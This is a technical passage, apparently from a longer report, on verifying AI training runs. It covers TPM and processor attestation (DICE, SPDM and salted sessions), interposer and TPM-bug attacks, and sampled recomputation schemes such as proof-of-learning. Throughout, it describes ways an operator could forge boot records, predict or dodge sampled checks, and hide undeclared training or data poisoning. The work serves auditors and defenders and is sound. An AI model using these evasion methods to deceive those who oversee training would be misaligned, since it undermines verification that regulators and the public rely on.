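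The root of trust turns these measurements into signing keys by the DICE method. In simplified form, let *U* be the chip's secret, *f* the root of trust's own firmware, *b* the platform firmware, *t* the TPM's public identity key and *c* a constant:

- s₁ = KDF(U, H(f))
- s₂ = KDF(s₁, H(b))
- s₃ = KDF(s₂, H(t))
- s₄ = KDF(s₃, c)

Changing the platform firmware changes s₂ and everything after it. Swapping the TPM changes s₃ and s₄. Early firmware signs with a key derived from s₃, and later software signs with a key derived from s₄. Since nobody can compute s₃ from s₄, an altered kernel cannot sign with the early firmware's key.

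A component called the DICE Protection Environment keeps these keys inside the root of trust and signs on behalf of the boot software. Without it, each boot stage would have to protect its own key and pass the next stage its key securely, which is difficult on a modern server processor.

### An SPDM session or an EK-salted session

The preferred remedy uses SPDM, the protocol that GPUs and network cards use to report their firmware. The boot proceeds as follows:

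1. The root of trust measures the platform firmware and derives a key from the result.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's public identity key and has the root of trust measure it. This changes the processor's key and puts the TPM's identity in the certificate for that key.
3. The firmware uses the new key to open an encrypted SPDM session with the TPM.
4. It creates a checkpoint in the TPM's storage, which disappears if the TPM resets and which only the current key can recreate.
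5. It has the root of trust measure a constant, which changes the key again, and opens a new session. Nothing that runs later can recreate the checkpoint.
6. It records the remaining measurements, preferably in the root of trust itself.
7. It passes the session to the bootloader, or the bootloader opens a new one after confirming that the TPM still has the same identity key.

If a message goes missing or arrives altered, the software closes the session and has the root of trust disable its current key until the next restart. The processor may have sent a few measurements to the TPM before step 3, which the Trusted Computing Group calls harmless but untrustworthy.

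If an interposer presents a different TPM in step 2, that TPM's identity goes into the certificate, where the verifier can see it. The firmware therefore does not need to check which TPM is the right one.

The other remedy, for servers without SPDM, uses an EK-salted session in place of the SPDM one. The firmware picks a random value, the salt, and encrypts it with the public half of the TPM's endorsement key (EK) or attestation key. Only the TPM with the matching private half can recover the salt, from which both sides derive a session key. The TPM uses the session key to compute an integrity code for its replies, so an interposer cannot send a command to another TPM and forge the answer. The firmware also gives the TPM the processor's public key, and the TPM then requires a signature made with the matching private key before anyone can use the objects created in the session.

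The Trusted Computing Group regards the salted session as a stopgap. The session still needs a root of trust inside the processor package, so it does not help a server that lacks one.

### What the verifier checks

The processor and the TPM do not decide whether they belong together. The verifier does, using a signed statement from the TPM about a protected object, such as a signing key, and the rule that governs its use. It checks the following:

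1. A manufacturer it trusts has signed the TPM's endorsement certificate, and the server's platform certificate lists that certificate's serial number.
2. The processor's certificates lead back to a device that the verifier knows or that the platform certificate lists.
3. Those certificates contain the approved firmware measurements and the identity of the same TPM.
4. The TPM's statement shows that the object can be used only with that processor's key.
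5. The server can use the object now, for example by signing a new nonce with it.

This list does not include an ordinary PCR quote. Even when the protected session exists, the Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers to judge the processor's firmware by measurements from the root of trust, or by values in TPM storage that only the processor's key can extend, rather than by PCR values. If software does use a PCR, it can have the TPM keep an audit digest, which proves that particular extend operations took place within the session.

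The recorder described earlier extends the manifest and the checkpoint into an ordinary PCR, and an interposer could replace either value. To meet this standard, the recorder would need to use the protected storage or an audited session. The same applies to IMA, which extends each new file into PCR 10.

### Attacks that the guidance leaves out

The Trusted Computing Group excludes several kinds of attack from the guidance:

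- reading secrets from the server's memory, either through a device with direct access or by cooling the memory so that it keeps its contents
- opening the processor's or the TPM's chip package
- stealing the secrets from which the TPM or the root of trust derives its keys
- tampering with the links between processors in a server with more than one
- exploiting unknown bugs in approved software
- interfering with signals inside either chip.

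An operator with a laboratory could attempt any of these. Many GPU servers have two processors, so the link between them is a practical weakness.

The guidance also covers only the TPM and the processor, but training runs on accelerators attached to the processor by other links. Google Cloud's list of physical threats includes malicious hardware on the PCIe and USB connectors and debugging equipment attached to the mainboard. An ordinary GPU does not encrypt its PCIe traffic, so a device on that link could change gradients while the processor, the TPM and the session between them all worked correctly.

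Bugs in the TPM can make an interposer unnecessary. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (August 2026) covers two flaws in the reference code that manufacturers can use to build TPMs. The first can make a TPM confirm that it holds a key when it does not. An operator could then enrol a key from an ordinary computer as an attestation key and use it to sign any register values. The second leaks information through RSA decryption timing, which can reveal the secret in the credential-activation exchange that ties an attestation key to a TPM.

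A TPM firmware update fixes both, but an operator that wants to cheat has no reason to install it and may be able to reinstall the old version afterwards. The verifier therefore has to protect itself, for example by using a newer enrolment protocol that reports the TPM's firmware version and detects keys held outside the TPM. It can also refuse RSA endorsement keys or set a deadline. The timing attack needs roughly one decryption per bit, so if a TPM takes 0.1 seconds per decryption, a deadline of 100 seconds leaves time for only about 1,000 of the 2,048 bits.

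### Which servers could use the remedies

The TPM and the host it connects to both need new features. The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.0 of its specification for SPDM sessions in December 2025. It sets requirements for the TPM but none for the host. The command that ties a TPM object to an SPDM session comes from version 1.84 of the TPM standard, according to aidangarske (2026), a developer who added support for the command to a software library. That version dates from March 2025.

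wolfSSL's *Announcing SPDM Support in wolfTPM* names two chips that can already encrypt the bus, Nuvoton's NPCT75x and NSING's NS350. They provide the encrypted connection, but not the processor's measurements or the link between the two identities.

The processor is the harder part to replace. It needs a root of trust that can hold measurements and sign for the boot software, and Caliptra is a natural candidate. According to Microsoft, it founded the Caliptra project with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022. In an article looking ahead to 2026, ABI Research wrote that no vendor had yet announced an individual product line. It also mentioned Microsoft's work on Project Kirkland, an open-source effort to secure the link between a processor's root of trust and a discrete TPM. Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown* reports that Caliptra 2.0 is standard in Azure's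 2025 fleet, but not that those servers protect the TPM connection.

No manufacturer appears to have named a server on sale that fully implements either remedy. A100 servers are unlikely to support them because they predate the specifications by years, and a TPM update alone would not give their processors the necessary root of trust. For these machines, a verifier should assume that anyone who can open the case can falsify the boot record.

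Linux offers a partial defence that works with existing TPMs. At start-up, the kernel has the TPM derive a key from an internal value that changes at every reset, then uses this key to protect its commands. A program can later check that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. If it does, according to the Linux kernel documentation, nobody has interfered with the kernel's commands since it started. This protects an unmodified kernel, but an operator who has already replaced the kernel can leave the defence out. It also does not cover the firmware's earlier measurements unless each boot stage passes the key's name to the next. In 2025, kernel developers agreed to turn the feature off by default (Sakkinen (2025), in *tpm: Disable TPM2_TCG_HMAC by default*), and one reviewer wrote that it needed more work before it provided meaningful security.

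### Firmware TPMs and confidential computing

A firmware TPM has no external bus for an interposer to attack, and nobody can move it to another server without moving the processor too. According to the Linux kernel documentation, firmware TPMs face different attacks, and most high-security environments require a discrete chip.

In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues extracted the secrets of firmware TPMs on AMD processors by disturbing the power supply. Someone with a TPM's secrets can sign any record at any time, even with the server switched off, whereas an interposer can only feed false measurements to a TPM that remains connected.

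A firmware TPM is probably the better choice for an operator with A100s if the attacker is a technician with a few minutes and cheap equipment. Neither type of TPM gives much assurance against an organisation with a laboratory and unlimited time.

Confidential computing is stronger because the processor encrypts the protected machine's memory and signs its own measurements inside the chip package, but physical attacks have still defeated it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed an interposer on a server's memory bus and extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel's protection. They also showed that the attack could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Tapping a fast, encrypted memory bus takes much more skill than altering messages on a slow TPM bus, so confidential computing makes forgery harder for the owner of the building, but not impossible.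 A stolen attestation key can also do wider damage because, until the manufacturer revokes it, its holder can forge reports without opening another server.

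## Checking accelerator results by recomputing samples

A verifier can check a training step by repeating it on hardware it trusts, using the same starting weights, batch of data and settings, and comparing the result with the weights the operator recorded. An operator that can forge a boot record still cannot change what the step should produce. The check tests what the accelerators did (claim 6), which boot records, file logs and firmware reports provide little evidence about. It also tests whether the stated data went into the step, which is part of claim 4. Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the run itself, so most proposals repeat only a random sample of it.

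### How many steps to check

Suppose the operator alters a fraction *f* of the steps and the verifier checks *k* steps, each drawn independently at random. A single check misses the altered steps with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

In the earlier example, the operator swapped the data for 100 of 100,000 steps, so *f* is 0.001. With 3,000 checks, P = 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. This assumes that an altered step never passes when the verifier repeats it.

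For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs roughly 3/*f* checks, so the cost rises steeply as the cheating becomes rarer:

| Altered steps out of 100,000 | *f* | Checks needed for 95% | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 95,000 | 95% |

The last row assumes that the verifier never draws the same step twice. Checking 3% of the 30-day run would take a cluster of the same size about 22 hours.

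To check a single step, the verifier needs the full state of the model just before it. For the trillion-parameter model described earlier, storing 14 TB at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million TB. If the operator stores only every hundredth state, the verifier has to check segments of 100 steps. If 100 altered steps were scattered at random, they would fall in about 95 of the 1,000 segments, and repeating 30 segments would give the verifier a 95% chance of hitting one. But an operator who alters 100 consecutive steps may fit them all into one segment, and the verifier would then have to repeat 950 segments for the same chance.

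Drawing the sample during the run avoids this problem. Each of the 1,000 hosts keeps its 14 GB share of the previous state until the verifier decides whether to check the step, then deletes it if the step won't be checked.

### A trusted processor and an untrusted GPU

Ge and colleagues draw their sample in this way. Their system for differentially private training is meant to catch the forged gradients described earlier. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor holds the model's trusted state, the random seeds and the checking program. Each step goes as follows:

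1. The GPU computes a gradient for every record in the batch, shrinks any that exceed a set limit, averages them and sends the average to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine rejects the average if it is larger than an honest one could be.
3. It then decides at random, usually with a probability of 10%, whether to check the step. The GPU cannot know the decision when it commits to its answer.
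4. If it selects the step, it puts a job in a queue, and spare processor cores recompute the gradient while training continues.
5. It releases the seed for the privacy noise, so that both sides can add the same noise and update their copies of the model. The GPU learns the noise too late to adjust its gradient to it.

The virtual machine issues a certificate only after every queued check has passed.

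The researchers tested the system with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and a virtual machine with 64 virtual processors. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 to turn structured data into text, and two sizes of RoBERTa, another older language model, to compare pairs of sentences. They also trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Workload | Share of steps checked | Extra training time | Chance of catching 50 forged steps |
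|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 4.4–14.9% | 99.5% |
| Language models | 15% | 11.7–30.2% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 2% | 13.0% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 5% | 30.6% | 92% |

The detection figures come from the sampling formula, with *f* as the share of steps checked and *k* as the number of forged steps. The image task has lower rates because each check takes about 20 times as much compute relative to a training step.

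Ge and colleagues chose 50 steps as their threshold because forging fewer gained the trainer little in their experiments. With 50 forged steps, the model's score improved by less than one point on every task except one, where it rose by about 2.3 points. That threshold makes sense if the concern is a company cheating to get a more accurate model. It is much less reassuring against backdoors, since a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant one. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that false gradients aimed repeatedly at one person's record could, in the worst case, harm privacy far more than the attacks they tested.

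No one has tried the method on a large cluster. Checks on the larger RoBERTa model took 3.4 times as much processor time as checks on the smaller one, and at higher checking rates the GPU had to wait for them. A processor could not keep up with a trillion-parameter model, so the trusted party would need its own accelerators.

### If the trusted processor is only measured

A server with a TPM but no confidential virtual machine could run the same checking program, and a quote could show that the server had booted an image containing it. Chantasantitam and colleagues warn that handing work to a standard GPU loses integrity unless the designer adds other measures. Sampled checks are such a measure, but they need a trustworthy checker. On a measured host, an administrator who gets into the program's memory could:

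- read the random generator's state, predict which steps it will select and forge only the others
- change the trusted copy of the weights directly, without involving the GPU
- turn a failed comparison into a pass
- restore an earlier state after a failed check and try again
- have the TPM sign a certificate for the result.

None of these actions changes the boot registers. The checks would still catch a faulty GPU or one with malicious firmware if the host's software remained intact, but they would do little against the operator.

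The remedy is to have an outside verifier choose the random samples and recompute them. The host then doesn't have to keep the choice secret or judge whether the results match. It only has to commit to each result before the verifier announces which samples it chose.

### Why honest results differ

A verifier cannot simply require identical weights, because two honest runs of the same computation often give different results. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after most operations, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the sum. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0 because −65,503 rounds to −65,504.

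Different chips add numbers in different ways. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and summed the products. The correct answer is 0.002, but while an A100 returned 0.0020, an L40S returned 0. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can lead to visibly different models.

Verifiers usually allow some difference between the original and recomputed results, but an attacker who controls the GPU could push every gradient slightly in the same direction without failing any single check. Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the differences they accept and abort the run if it passes a limit. When a difference is unusually large, the virtual machine repeats the calculation at higher precision to check whether rounding explains it. For GPT-2, the chance that a run passes with accepted differences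 totalling more than 9.5 times the largest gradient allowed in one step is at most 5%. These limits apply to one combination of GPU and software, so a new GPU model requires fresh calibration.

Tolerances matter most if the operator cheats a little in every step. If it replaces 0.1% of the records in every batch, any sample will include altered steps, but a loose tolerance might accept them all. Replacing a whole batch should be easier to detect, because it should change the update far more than rounding does.

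### Proof-of-learning and its critics

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed committing to the training steps in a hash tree and letting a verifier recompute chosen intervals. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues named the approach in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They mainly wanted to settle disputes over stolen models. In their scheme, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between saves. The verifier repeats some of the intervals and accepts each one if its own weights end up close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues argued that forging these records would take at least as much computation as training the model.

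*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon refuted that claim by presenting a forgery that takes less computation. The attacker invents a series of checkpoints that lie very close together, then alters the training data so that training on it hardly moves the weights. Each invented checkpoint is therefore within the tolerance of the next.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack needed lenient verification settings. On one image dataset, it worked with intervals of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%, but failed when they made both ten times smaller. Their own attacks needed less computation and worked under a range of settings. One weakness they identified was how the original scheme chose its samples. To save computation, it checked the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the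 assumption that forged logs would contain big jumps. An attacker who knew this rule could control which intervals the verifier checked.

The measure of closeness is another weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces a huge set of weights to one number, so more than one checkpoint can pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how noise affects training. They considered commitments promising.

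Selecting samples at random after the operator has made a commitment prevents the operator from controlling which samples are checked. The check still allows a tolerance, and an operator could still secretly train a model on undeclared data and then stage a "live" run that appears to produce that model.

### Sampling with a tolerance in 2026

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer form of the method on three small networks with up to 500,000 parameters. In this design, the trainer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, and the verifier repeats ten random segments of 50 steps. The checks rejected every run in which the trainer had tampered with the gradients throughout or mislabelled some of the data.

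Runs with missing work were harder to catch. When the trainer skipped 10% of the steps and made up the log entries for them, between 31% and 49% of the runs passed, depending on the network, whereas the formula predicts at most 35%. No runs passed when the trainer skipped half the steps. The researchers also looked for signs of fabrication in the logged gradient statistics, but none of their detectors did much better than chance.

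A loose tolerance can hide skipped training steps. For the image network, honest recomputation varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights had moved, depending on the verifier's calibration. In one run, the verifier sampled a segment in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, and the segment still passed. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their logs to survive recomputation, the kind of attack that broke the original scheme.

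They also identify a flaw in drawing a fixed number of samples during a run. Once the trainer has seen the last draw, it knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The fix is to give every segment the same independent chance of selection, as Ge and colleagues do with individual steps.

### Exact replay

The alternative to a tolerance is to make every computation reproducible to the last bit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained this way, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. The training software fixes the order of addition in every sum, both within each GPU and between servers, and keeps the data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. It also makes random numbers depend only on a seed and a position. The team published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint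 for every hundredth step. An auditor can replay a step on a single ordinary computer and should get the published hash.

The exactly reproducible software ran about five times slower than optimised PyTorch on the same six servers, even though the team used 8-bit arithmetic to save time. Hashing the model's state took another six seconds per step, about 21% of the running time. Few developers of large models would accept a fivefold slowdown to satisfy an auditor.

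Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until together they have covered the whole run, because a sample can miss a backdoor that needs only a few data points. This could expose even one altered step, but the checking would take at least as much compute as the training, about 32,000 H100-hours.

Hawkeye has the auditor do the extra work instead of the developer. Badash and colleagues worked out how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add numbers, then wrote a program that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The developer can train at full speed on A100s and only has to tell the auditor which GPU it used. But the program does not yet cover attention (a central operation in language models), convolutions or other manufacturers' chips, and nobody has used it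 to replay a full training step.

As of late 2026, exact replay works for a model of about a billion parameters, but with high overhead. Sampling with a tolerance has lower overhead, but the published tests cover only much smaller models, and none shows that the method would catch a careful forger.

### Fixing the record before the draw

Every version of the method fails if the operator can choose its answer after learning which steps the verifier will check. The chained checkpoint records described earlier can prevent this:

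1. The recorder adds the step to the chain and to the TPM's job register.
2. The verifier collects a quote, then draws a random number to decide whether to check the step.
3. If it selects the step, the operator hands over the states before and after it and the batch. The verifier hashes them and compares the hashes with the quoted record.
4. The verifier repeats the step and compares the weights.

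Recomputation gives the verifier the expected value it lacked in the swapped-batch example. If the verifier samples a step where the batch was swapped, it can recompute the weights from the declared batch and detect the swap because they differ from the recorded weights.

The chain also keeps the steps in order, which makes it hard to splice runs together. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the last state must also match the submitted model, or a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The verifier can check every link by comparing hashes, without repeating any training.

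The operator can make an equally binding commitment without a TPM by sending each hash straight to the verifier, and a device on the TPM's bus cannot alter a hash that the verifier already holds. A TPM quote adds a link between the commitment and a particular machine's boot record. Quotes archived in a public log can also show an auditor who arrives after the run that the operator fixed the records in that order.

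### Data and weights that the developer wants to keep secret

The verifier needs the actual data and weights for the steps it repeats. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which uses proof-of-learning to check compliance with rules on large training runs, predicts that developers will refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. The 2020 hash-tree proposal partly addresses this objection because the developer discloses only the data for the chosen intervals, but even one checkpoint from late in training reveals nearly the whole model.

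A small cluster that both sides trust might solve this. To check 3% of the steps while the example cluster of 8,000 A100s trains, the verifier would need about 240 GPUs of the same speed. These could be newer GPUs in confidential mode, running a checking program that both sides have approved and that returns only a pass or a fail. The developer would then need confidential computing for only a small fraction of its hardware. But the checking GPUs would round differently from the A100s, so the verifier would need either a tolerance or a complete version of Hawkeye.

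### Work outside the recorded run

Recomputation can check only the steps that the operator has recorded. SciCheck's ledger excludes exploratory runs by design, and an undeclared run on another cluster leaves nothing to sample. Recomputation also cannot identify the machine that did the work, because a correct update looks the same whichever GPU produced it.

Undeclared work can enter a declared run through the initial weights. If the operator starts from weights that it trained secretly and presents them as random, every later step will still pass recomputation. The verifier should therefore generate the initial weights itself from the declared seed and compare them with the first record. It has no similar test for the dataset. If an undeclared model wrote part of the training data, the declared run can still replay perfectly.
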